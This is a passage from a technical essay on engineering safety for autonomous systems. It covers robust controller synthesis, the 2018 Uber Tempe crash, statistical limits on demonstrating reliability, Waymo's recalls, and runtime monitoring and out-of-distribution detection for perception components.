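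| Assumptions hold, guarantees fail | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The middle ranking scores a controller higher if it keeps its guarantees after an assumption is violated, which the plain implication does not. The cooperative ranking suits an environment that is another part of the same machine. It ranks the failure of both sides last, so the arbiter that grants nothing would get the worst score. Bloem and colleagues compared eleven approaches to synthesis and found none that met all four goals.

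### Too few assumptions

Leaving assumptions out causes the opposite problem. Suppose a warehouse robot must never hit a wall, and its specification contains no assumptions about walls. A synthesis program has to allow for walls that move and strike the robot, so it reports that the specification is unrealisable, meaning that no controller can satisfy it. Once an engineer adds the assumption that walls stay still, the program can build a controller. This assumption is easy to forget because people take it for granted.

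The braking car needs such assumptions too, because no controller can stop it in time if a crate lands on the road 5 m ahead. But when an assumption that makes a specification achievable fails, the specification no longer requires the system to do anything. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, warn that engineers may choose assumptions mainly to make a controller possible rather than to describe the real surroundings.

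### Small and large violations

The braking car's controller is not a synthesised one looking for loopholes. At dusk it still orders full braking at any report of 38 m or less, so the result depends on how badly the detector performs. Suppose its error can now reach 6 m instead of 3 m. In the last frame before the controller orders braking, the obstacle may be only just over 32 m away. The car travels 2 m before the next frame and 8 m during the rest of the delay, which leaves 22 m of the 25 m that the brakes need. It hits the obstacle at up to

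√(20² − 2 × 8 × 22) = √48 ≈ 7 m/s,

or 25 km/h. If the detector reports nothing, the car hits the obstacle at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. The specification permits both.

For any maximum error *e* between 3 and 28 m, the same calculation gives an impact speed of 4√(*e* − 3) m/s. The speed rises steeply at first, and an error only 1 m larger than promised leads to a collision at 4 m/s. If the supplier had stated the 6 m figure for dusk, the integrator could have raised the braking threshold to 41 m, or limited the car to just under 19 m/s (68 km/h) after sunset. Neither change would help if the detector reported nothing.

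### Limits on how much may go wrong

Researchers have proposed several ways to make a specification apply after an assumption is violated. One is to require k-resilience. A controller is k-resilient if it keeps all its guarantees when at most *k* violations occur between violation-free periods that are each long enough for it to recover. Georgescu and colleagues describe a version in which these periods must last at least *b* steps.

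The braking car with the 48 m threshold, which tolerates five missed frames in a row, already has this property, with *k* = 5 and *b* = 1. With the 38 m threshold, *k* is 0. The engineers must decide in advance which assumption may fail, how often, and how long the recovery may take. If tolerating more violations of one assumption means tolerating fewer of another, a program can list the best compromises, but someone has to choose among them. Even a large *k* helps little at dusk, because half an hour of poor light lasts 18,000 frames.

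Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues (2012), in *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY*, define robustness without *k*. A system is robust if finitely many violations of its assumptions cause only finitely many violations of its guarantees. Their program, RATSY, records each step at which an assumption or a guarantee fails. It accepts a controller only if the guarantee failures eventually stop whenever the assumption failures stop.

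A robust version of the two-client arbiter can respond to two simultaneous requests by granting one, discarding the other and then continuing as normal. In simulations, one violation of an assumption usually caused at most one failure. But robustness made the circuits much larger. With ten clients, the circuit's description grew from 1,072 lines to 90,215, and the time to produce it rose from under a second to 58 minutes.

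This definition suits an arbiter, which can lose one request and carry on. It is almost useless for the braking car, because a collision counts as one failure, so a car that crashes once after one bad frame is robust in this sense. RATSY does not require an estimate of how many violations will occur, but the engineers must have written down the assumption, and the controller must be able to detect when it is violated. An arbiter can detect two simultaneous requests, but the braking car cannot tell that a reported distance is wrong. Detecting such violations is a separate problem.

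### Guarantees that weaken with the assumptions

Another approach lets the guarantees weaken only as far as the assumptions have. Nayak, Neider and Zimmermann (2022), in *Robustness-by-Construction Synthesis*, use robust linear temporal logic, which replaces "true" and "false" with five values. For the condition that *p* always holds, they are:

| Value | What happens to *p* |
|---|---|
| 1111 | It holds at every step |
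| 0111 | It fails at some steps, but from some point on it always holds |
| 0011 | It keeps failing, but also keeps holding again |
| 0001 | It holds at least once, but eventually stops holding for good |
| 0000 | It never holds |

The implication *A* → *G* is fully true only if the value of *G* is at least as high as that of *A*. If the assumption fails for a while and then holds forever, the guarantee may also fail for a while but must then hold forever. Engineers do not have to list possible violations or say how serious each one is, because the logic defines the grades.

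A controller built by the original method guarantees a minimum value in the worst case, but nothing requires it to do better when conditions are easier. Nayak and colleagues add monitors that detect when a higher value has become possible, so that the controller can change its strategy to reach it. They prove that computing such a strategy is, in the worst case, no harder than ordinary synthesis from linear temporal logic, although that already takes a great deal of computation.

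The five values describe patterns over unlimited time, so they do not measure the size of a violation. One bad frame and a million bad frames both give 0111 if all later frames are good, and an error of 4 m counts the same as one of 28 m. To make guarantees weaken in proportion to such errors, engineers have to supply their own measures of severity for both the assumption and the guarantee. The choice of measure matters because, in the braking car, impact energy rises in proportion to the excess error but impact speed does not.

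### Learning a weaker specification

All these methods set the response to violations before the system enters service. Georgescu and colleagues instead start from a recording of a violation and look for a new specification. The new assumptions must allow the recorded behaviour, the new guarantees must be no stronger than the old ones, and there must be a controller that satisfies the new specification. Deleting every assumption and guarantee would meet these conditions, so the difficulty is to keep as much of the original specification as possible.

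Georgescu and colleagues' program weakens a rule by narrowing the circumstances in which it applies, by adding an alternative to what it requires, or by replacing "immediately" with "eventually". If no controller can satisfy the weakened rules, a synthesis tool returns a way for the surroundings to defeat any controller, and the program uses this to decide what to weaken next. Among repairs with the same guarantees, Georgescu and colleagues prefer the one that weakens the assumptions least. Engineers usually want the weakest possible assumptions, but a single recording gives little evidence about the surroundings, and a bad guess may force the program to give up a guarantee after the next violation.

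In one of the five case studies, an arbiter controls access to a data bus and must never grant access while the bus is locked. Its specification assumes that the bus is never locked. When a lock violated this assumption, an earlier method removed both the assumption and the rule, so the repaired arbiter could ignore locks. The new program keeps every guarantee. It assumes instead that a locked bus always becomes available again and that no client makes a request in the meantime.

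Another case study, of a mine pump, went less well. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because it could cause an explosion. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together, but the recording shows both at once. Georgescu and colleagues point out that a sensible repair is to run the pump when the water is high and there is no methane. They add that logic alone cannot determine which rule matters more, so someone who knows the danger of methane must choose.

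The program found a different repair. According to the paper's abstract, the repairs in the case studies preserve all the original guarantees, but the pump specification printed in the appendix weakens the methane rule. The pump may now run in the step after a methane reading if methane and high water are both present in that step. The specification also adds an assumption that methane and high water are never both present while the pump is running.

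If they do coincide, and the controller leaves the pump off and the methane then clears, the water rule requires the pump to run at the next step while the methane rule requires it to stay off. The controller can be sure of meeting the specification only by switching the pump on at once, which makes the new assumption false and so frees the controller from its guarantees. The repaired specification therefore requires the one action that could blow up the mine. The arbiter that grants nothing exploits the same loophole.

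The search is also slow. The pump has only three yes-or-no variables, but the program examined more than 4,500 candidate specifications. Georgescu and colleagues accept that the search cannot yet run while a system is operating, and suggest that engineers predict violations and prepare repairs beforehand. The method would then be another way of handling known unknowns.

### The crash in Tempe

An assumption can also be built into the software without appearing in any statement of operating conditions. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber limited tests in the area to mapped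 routes and speeds of up to 45 mph, but allowed them at night and in most weather. The car was on a mapped route and a dry road, travelling at just under 45 mph.

Radar detected the woman 5.6 s before the impact, when the car was more than 100 m away and travelling at about 20 m/s. The car needs 35 m to brake to a stop from that speed. The sensors therefore detected her in time for the car to stop, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian and did not predict that she would cross the car's path until it was too late.

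The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a goal that depended on its type. For example, it normally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. It assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crossing, but could predict that they would cross if it kept identifying them as pedestrians. It treated objects of unknown type, labelled "other", as stationary. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions.

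| Seconds before impact | Type | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
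| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time Uber's system changed the pedestrian's object type, it discarded the evidence that she was moving across the road. The design worked only if objects mostly kept the same type, and Uber's test restrictions did not cover objects that changed type repeatedly.

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 s before impact. To avoid braking hard for false alarms, Uber had programmed a one-second pause, during which the system neither braked nor alerted the operator. After the pause, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently. It did not brake hard to lessen an unavoidable impact, which is the laziness that Bloem and colleagues describe. If the car had braked at the system's maximum of 7 m/s² from the start of the pause, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 8 m/s instead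 of 17 m/s. With Uber's limit on how abruptly braking could build up, the impact speed would have been about 15 m/s.

According to the NTSB, the probable cause of the crash was that the operator was distracted by her phone and did not watch the road. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, among other factors. Bloem and colleagues describe a synthesis method that hands hopeless situations to a human operator. Their method requires a warning in advance, whereas Uber's alert came 0.2 s before the impact.

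WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes an NTSB report stating that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The final report is more qualified, since the software could in principle predict such a crossing. A pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk is hardly an unknown unknown, and the NTSB described the risk from the system's limitations as anticipated. But the engineers may not have foreseen how the changing object types and the discarded positions would combine.

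Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when it reclassifies the object, and to brake hard even when it cannot prevent a collision. Fortune (2019) reported Uber's estimate that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact, though Uber already knew the details of the crash when it made that estimate.

A more general rule might have helped, even if nobody had foreseen these details. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020) suggest rules for situations that designers did not consider, such as "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down". They illustrate the idea with a picture of drivers in Japan in 2011 who turned round when they saw a tsunami on the road ahead. A car with a rule to get away from danger could do the same, even if its designers had never thought of tsunamis.

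These rules are proposals that Marron and colleagues did not test. In Tempe, an object that the system kept reclassifying for more than a second could have counted as "not understood". But engineers have to define that term using sensor data before a car can follow the rule, and too broad a definition would make the car slow down for harmless objects such as drifting plastic bags.

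## Estimating the failures that testing has not found

A rule such as "slow down when you cannot understand what is happening" may help with events that nobody foresaw, but engineers cannot use it to estimate how often such events will cause a failure. Testing can put an upper limit on that frequency, even when nobody knows the causes. More testing allows a lower limit, but the limit holds only if the test conditions resemble those in service.

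### What failure-free testing proves

Suppose the braking car makes *n* test approaches to an obstacle and stops in time on every one. If each approach fails independently with probability *p*, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that brings this probability down to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln 0.05 / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*.

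By the statistical rule of three, engineers who see 300 approaches without a failure can claim, with 95% confidence, a failure rate of at most 1%. To claim at most one failure in a million approaches, they need three million without a failure, which would take 5.7 years at one a minute, day and night.

The car's true failure rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. The 95% means that a car with a failure rate above 3/*n* would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time, which is different from a 95% probability that the car meets the claim.

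The rule's great advantage is that it needs no list of causes. A collision counts as a failure whether the cause was glare, a sofa or something no engineer has imagined, so the bound covers unknown unknowns too. But the test approaches must be independent and randomly sampled from those the car will make in service. A thousand approaches to the same crate on the same afternoon are closer to one trial than to a thousand because their outcomes are correlated, as they are for consecutive camera frames. Strictly, any change to the software also resets the count to zero.

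### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation commonly requires that a catastrophic failure occur no more than once in 10⁹ flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes three billion hours without a failure. Running without a break, a single system would need about 342,000 years, and 10,000 systems would need about 34 years.

Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) for software whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must not exceed 10⁻⁹. Software that just met this limit would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours before failing, so engineers testing 10,000 copies at once should expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

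They also considered ways to shorten testing. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the falling failure rate. In an experiment they cite, one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but at ten inputs a second the last of those bugs alone would take some 340,000 years to appear. Another is to run tests faster than real time, which helps only with systems that seldom receive an input. A system with one input a day could in theory reach the target in 1.3 years of testing at 0.1 s per input, whereas a flight control system already handles ten or more inputs every second.

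Another idea is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and choose the output by a vote among the versions. Their failure probabilities can be multiplied to give a tiny combined probability only if the versions fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment could establish independence at such low failure rates.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, came to the same conclusion by asking what a clean record predicts. If an assessor starts with no reason to favour any failure rate over another, then after *t* hours without a failure the probability of surviving another *s* hours is

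*t* / (*t* + *s*).

For *s* = *t* this is one half, so a system that has run for a year without failing has only an even chance of running for a second year without failing. Littlewood and Strigini considered other evidence, such as a careful development process or a good record with earlier products, and found it too weak to raise that chance enough.

Both papers prove that nobody could show beforehand that a given program is that reliable, but neither proves that such reliable software cannot exist. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level but also acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

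### What driverless fleets have shown

Road vehicles face a less extreme test if the comparison is with human drivers. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving at 25 mph around the clock would need about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take far longer, because it needs about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

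These figures once seemed to put road testing out of reach, but fleets have grown. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, reported in a 2026 update that it was driving over 4 million miles a week. At that pace 275 million miles take about 16 months. By the end of June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, and it compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

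| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Chance cannot explain the difference for any of the three outcomes. The last row is the least certain because it is based on only about three crashes, compared with the 58 expected at the human rate. But the 95% confidence interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, so even the upper end is far below 58.

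The same miles are too few to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths over that distance. A fleet with no deaths would narrowly fail Kalra and Paddock's test, and a fleet with one would fail it by a wide margin. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result and does not report deaths separately.

The comparison excludes freeways, and Waymo's cities get no appreciable snow. The comparison also pools all software versions, since dividing the miles among them would leave too few for each. Among injury crashes, the smallest significant reduction is 48%, for front-to-rear collisions. This category includes crashes in which a car hits the vehicle ahead and crashes in which it is hit from behind, so the figure does not show whether braking for phantom obstacles contributes.

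*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, gives a more modest estimate. After excluding incidents too minor for a person to report to the police, it found a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. The institute could not calculate a rate for any other company because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

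### Adding prior belief

A regulator would like to know the probability that a car meets a limit, but the rule of three does not provide it. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* distinguishes the aleatory probability of failure, a property of the system that is generally unknown, from the epistemic probability, which reflects what an assessor can know from the evidence.

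To calculate an epistemic probability, the assessor has to start from a prior belief. An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a complete curve that gives a weight to every possible failure rate, and few engineers could defend the shape they chose. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues applied to driverless cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), requires only a partial statement of belief. For example, the engineers might be 90% sure that the failure rate is no higher than some very low value *ε*. The assessor considers every curve that fits this statement and uses the result for the least favourable one.

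Suppose the claim is that the failure rate is at most *p*, where *p* is greater than *ε*, and the cars complete *n* miles without a failure. Let *θ* be the prior confidence that the rate is at most *ε*. The least favourable curve puts all of *θ* exactly at *ε*, where a good system is least likely to have a clean record. It puts the rest just above *p*, where a bad system is most likely to have one. The confidence in the claim after testing is then at least

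*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

For the human death rate, with *ε* a hundred times lower, this formula gives the distance the cars must drive without a death to reach 95% confidence that they are no worse than human drivers:

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most *ε* | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

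An engineer who starts out undecided needs almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's distance, and a sceptic needs more. Starting with 90% confidence, based on strong prior evidence, cuts the distance by three quarters, but someone has to justify that figure. A proof like the one for the braking car, with tests of each assumption, could be part of the justification. The other 10% has to allow for every way that evidence might mislead, including ways nobody has thought of.

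A failure during testing makes the analysis harder, because the engineers must then also state a lower limit on the failure rate. Without one, the least favourable curve gives the good systems failure rates so close to zero that the failure would almost prove this system is not one of them.

Prior belief does not justify the claim of one failure in 10⁹ hours. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a system fails at most once in 10¹¹ hours. If 10,000 copies then run for a year without a failure, the guaranteed confidence that the system fails at most once in 10⁹ hours rises from 90% to 90.8%. Nearly all of that confidence comes from the prior, which Littlewood and Strigini thought nobody could support.

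Confidence in an old software version can partly carry over to a new one. If the engineers are 95% confident that the old version met the limit and 99% confident that the new one is no worse, they can be at least 94% confident that the new one meets it. However, they need separate evidence to support the 99%.

### The chance that the next event is new

Failure counts do not show how much of the world the tests have missed. A car may have had no failures because it handles everything, or because it has so far met only ordinary traffic. A method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, and credited to Alan Turing, estimates the chance that the next event will be of a kind never seen before:

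number of kinds seen exactly once / number of events observed.

Suppose the braking car's engineers log 10,000 obstacles and sort them into kinds, such as parked vans, fallen branches and sofas. If 40 kinds appear exactly once, the chance that the next obstacle is of a new kind is about 40 / 10,000, or 0.4%.

To see why, the engineers can remove any one obstacle from the log and check whether its kind appears among the other 9,999. It will be missing only if that kind occurred once, which is true of 40 of the 10,000 obstacles. If the order of the obstacles does not matter, the next obstacle should be of a new kind at about the same rate, 40 in 10,000, so the engineers should expect nearly four new kinds over the next 1,000 obstacles.

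The estimate has a margin of error. An approximation that Warren Esty published in 1983 gives its standard error, where *f*₁ is the number of kinds seen once, *f*₂ the number seen twice and *n* the number of events. When *f*₁ is small compared with *n*, it is roughly

√(*f*₁ + 2*f*₂) / *n*.

With 20 kinds seen twice, the standard error is √80 / 10,000, or 0.09%, so the true figure probably lies between 0.2% and 0.6%.

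The rule of three gives a likely upper limit on the frequency of any one kind of obstacle missing from a log, while Good-Turing estimation gives the combined frequency of all the missing kinds. If a particular kind is missing from a log of 10,000 obstacles, it probably makes up less than 0.03% of obstacles. But there may be dozens of missing kinds, and together they can easily reach 0.4%. An engineer who dismisses each strange object as too rare to matter may therefore underestimate how often the system will meet one of them, even if each is as rare as the engineer thinks.

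Software testers also use this method. *STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery* (Marcel Böhme, 2018) applied it to fuzzing, in which a tool runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. The kinds can be paths through the program's code. If a test runs a million random inputs and 50 paths were each taken by only one input, the next input has about a 0.005% chance of taking a new path. If every undiscovered bug lies on a new path, the chance that the next input exposes one is no higher. A tester can therefore estimate the remaining risk even after a campaign that found no bugs.

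Many modern fuzzers break this estimate's assumption of random sampling. They keep the inputs that reached new code and generate variations of them, so the chance of finding a given error grows as the campaign goes on. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), found that the standard estimators then substantially underestimate the risk, and developed estimators that correct for the changing probabilities. A tester who relied on the standard ones might stop a campaign that needed to run orders of magnitude longer. Lee and Böhme, in *How Much Is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024), kept the assumption of random sampling and searched for an estimator suited to each data set. The resulting estimators typically had a mean squared error about 80% of Good-Turing's.

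For a car, the estimate also depends on how people sort the events. If "object on the road" is a single kind, a sofa is not a new kind of event and the estimate falls towards zero, but if each object counts as its own kind, every event is new and the estimate is 100%. The useful categories separate events to which the car might respond differently, but engineers who do not understand the detector can only guess what those categories are. An obstacle that the detector misses might never enter the log unless the test car has a second sensor or a human observer.

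The calculation does not account for severity. A plastic bag and a person lying in the road each count as one kind. The engineers could count only dangerous kinds, but if just two of the 40 were dangerous, the resulting estimate of 0.02% would be very uncertain and would not measure how much harm the next dangerous kind might do.

The estimate also applies only to the conditions that the engineers sampled. A log from Phoenix in summer gives no information about Denver in January, however many miles it covers. Even in Phoenix, the estimate goes out of date as new vehicles and new kinds of street furniture appear.

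### How an unforeseen event becomes known

On 11 December 2023 a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup that faced backwards and sat at an angle across the centre turn lane and a traffic lane. A Waymo car hit the pickup. The tow truck did not stop, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. According to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), neither car had a passenger, nobody was hurt and the damage was minor. The software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move because the pickup and the tow truck kept pointing in different directions.

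Waymo began installing a fix on 20 December and had updated the whole fleet by 12 January. In February, after talks with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), it filed a recall of the old software. Fronteras Desk's *Waymo issues recall after 2 vehicles collide with same tow truck* reports that this was the company's first recall and affected about 444 vehicles.

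Waymo described the situation as rare but did not say whether any engineer had considered it beforehand. Its engineers almost certainly knew about tow trucks, but if no one had thought of a vehicle that persistently points away from its direction of travel, the first collision turned an unknown unknown into something they could write into a specification and test. The first collision did not help the second car, because people still had to notice it, find the cause and change the program.

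Cars with identical software share its flaws, so where one fails, the next is likely to fail too, whereas human drivers make different mistakes from one another. Shared software also lets a single update correct every car. For statistical purposes, however, the two collisions with the towed pickup were nearly one event. Counting the second separately in a Good-Turing estimate would have lowered the estimated probability of encountering a new kind of failure, because the towed pickup would no longer be a kind seen only once.

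A software fault caused repeated errors on a larger scale in 2026, when Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists five events on 19 April in which cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had either failed to recognise the zones or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Waymo recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles, and all its driverless cars had a new version by 29 June.

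Construction zones were an obvious known unknown, and their danger to this software was well documented by June, but the fix was not enough. Eight more incidents occurred in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that Waymo updated the software again on 6 November, and three days later three cars drove into lanes that cones marked as closed. California banned the cars from its freeways. According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Waymo then withdrew from freeways nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles, and no collisions or injuries were reported from the 11 autumn incidents. For now, the remedy is to restrict the conditions in which the cars operate.

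Knowing about a failure is therefore not enough to remove it. In a reliability growth model of the kind that Butler and Finelli examined, each fix counts as a bug removed, but a fix may cover only the form of the fault that engineers have already seen.

### Whether anyone can quantify unknown unknowns

Leahy and colleagues say that designers cannot model what they do not know about. This is correct for any particular event, because nobody can calculate how an unimagined object will move or look to a camera.

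Estimating how often unlisted events occur as a group is easier, because it needs no description of any of them. The 0.4% in the braking example is too broad, since it includes kinds that the engineers had thought of but not yet seen, such as an escaped horse. They can separate these by listing every kind they can imagine before collecting data. Suppose 34 of the 40 kinds seen once were on that list and six were not. The argument about removing an obstacle from the log also applies to the unlisted kinds alone, so the chance that the next obstacle is neither on the list nor in the log is about 6 / 10,000, or 0.06%. This is an estimate of unknown unknowns, but it rests on only six kinds, so the true figure could well be nearly twice as high.

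Engineers can estimate how often unknown unknowns occur and use failure-free testing to put an upper bound on how often they cause harm, but only for the conditions sampled. The claim that unknown unknowns cannot be quantified at all is therefore too strong. Neither method can demonstrate a rate as low as one failure in 10⁹ hours in a practical amount of time, and a very rare event may still kill someone. The larger weakness is that both methods assume future events will come from the same source as the recorded ones. When the surroundings change, as Rueß and Burton expect, 3/*n* and the number of kinds of event seen only once will not reflect the change.

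## Detecting that a component is outside its specified conditions

A car that leaves the conditions in which engineers tested it may keep driving as if nothing had changed. In *Our assumptions will very likely be wrong; the unexpected will probably occur*, Fisher (2023) therefore advises engineers to write down their assumptions about the surroundings and check them while the system runs. A monitor can check these assumptions by comparing measurements with stated limits, comparing a component's outputs with one another, or scoring how far an input differs from the training data.

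### Comparing measurements with limits

The simplest monitor reads a sensor and applies a rule from the specification. The proof for the braking car depends on several assumptions, and some are much easier to check than others.

| Assumption | What a monitor can read | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed is at most 20 m/s | Speedometer | A faulty speedometer |
| A frame arrives every 0.1 s | Clock and time stamps | An old image with a new time stamp |
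| It is daylight | Light sensor | A low sun, which registers as plenty of light |
| The road has enough grip | Wheel slip during braking | Ice that the wheels have not yet reached |
| The obstacle is in the car's path by 35 m | Nothing in advance | A crate that falls off a lorry |
| The report is within 3 m of the true distance | Nothing directly | Any error that looks plausible |

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built a rule-based monitor for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The monitor takes the aircraft's position and attitude from other sensors and checks six ranges, such as a roll of at most 10° to either side. The operating conditions also include clear weather, but the monitor could not check this because the dataset contained no weather readings. When the team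 added artificial fog to the images, the position and attitude stayed the same, so the monitor could not detect the fog.

Such rules are short enough for engineers to verify, and they can work on real machines. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a robotic arm for capturing space debris. The arm's monitors detected faults that engineers had deliberately introduced. The experiments also showed that some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation conflicted with the limits of the physical hardware.

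### Comparing outputs with one another

The braking car cannot compare a report with the true distance, but it can compare two reports. At 20 m/s it gets 2 m closer to a stationary obstacle between frames. If both reports are within 3 m of the truth, then

−8 ≤ *r*₂ − *r*₁ ≤ 4.

If two reports concern the same obstacle, a larger change between them proves that at least one was outside what the supplier promised. Both reports can still be wrong when the change is smaller, because a detector that always overstates the distance by 20 m passes this check every time.

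Comparing reports over a longer interval exposes some steady errors. After *n* frames, the reported distance should have fallen by 2*n* metres, give or take 6 m. A detector that overstates every distance by 50% will report a fall of 3*n* metres, which is outside the permitted range once *n* reaches 7. The comparison still misses the constant excess of 20 m, because that error does not change the reported fall.

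Comparing the camera with a radar could also detect that. If the radar is accurate to within 1 m and the camera to within 3 m, their readings can differ by at most 4 m while both are within their limits. A larger difference shows that at least one sensor is outside its limits, but not which one. An obstacle that neither sensor detects causes no disagreement.

Dario and colleagues describe other consistency checks, such as whether a detected object has a plausible size, changes its label or disappears between frames. A check on labels might have raised an alarm in Tempe, where Uber's software kept reclassifying the pedestrian. Engineers can also derive monitors for black-box programs from the protocol that the programs' messages should follow, as van den Heuvel (2024) does in *Correctly Communicating Software*. These monitors can miss a wrong distance if the message containing it follows the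 protocol.

A failure that looks like normal operation is especially hard to detect. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (Tematelewo, 2024) studies rain gauges blocked by dust or debris. A blocked gauge reports zero, which is also the most common correct reading, so no threshold on the reading can reveal the fault. Similarly, a blinded obstacle detector reports an empty road. Existing methods compare each gauge with its neighbours. They worked well when single gauges failed but had trouble with large clusters of failures, such as a dust storm might cause. Two new methods that consider all the gauges together did better on clusters.

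### Scoring unfamiliar images

Out-of-distribution detection estimates whether an input comes from the same source as the training data. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the general form, in which software calculates a score for the input and treats the input as familiar if the score reaches a threshold.

One common score uses the network's own output. A classifier produces a raw number *f*ₖ for each class *k*, and the score is

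the largest exp(*f*ₖ) / the sum of exp(*f*ₖ) over all classes.

Suppose the classes are vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist. Raw outputs of 4, 1 and 0 for one image give a score of 0.94, while outputs of 1.2, 1 and 0.8 for another give 0.40. With a threshold of 0.8, the software accepts the first image and raises an alarm for the second. A higher threshold would catch more unfamiliar images but also reject more familiar ones.

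A sealed unit might not expose its raw outputs. An integrator who has the camera images and a sample of the training data could instead use a method that Dario and colleagues tested. It measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, variety of pixel values and number of edges, and rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images. It would probably miss a sofa on the road, because a sofa barely changes any of these measurements.

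### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of unfamiliar frames and raises a false alarm on 5% of familiar ones. If one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar, then 10,000 frames produce on average 0.95 correct alarms and 0.05 × 9,999 ≈ 500 false ones. The share of alarms that are correct is

0.95 / (0.95 + 499.95) ≈ 1 / 527,

or about one in 530. At ten frames a second, the braking car would have its 500 false alarms in under 17 minutes. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.0095%, or one familiar frame in 10,500.

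The car could wait for five alarms in a row before it reacts. If false alarms were independent, five in a row would occur only about once in 89 hours. But successive images resemble one another, so false alarms cluster, as misses do. The car also travels 8 m while it waits for the four extra frames, and even if frames were independent, only 77% of unfamiliar events lasting five frames would set off all five alarms. Waiting is more practical for a rain gauge, whose operator can collect readings for several days before sending a technician.

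### Familiar images and wrong answers

An image classifier can make errors on familiar images and label unfamiliar ones correctly. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) measured how many of a classifier's errors a perfect out-of-distribution detector would catch. They simulated the detector using their own record of which images came from outside the training distribution. Even when the unfamiliar images showed kinds of object for which the classifier had no label, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most cases. It missed more when the team had blurred or brightened the images or altered them to deceive the network, and in those cases it also rejected many correct answers.

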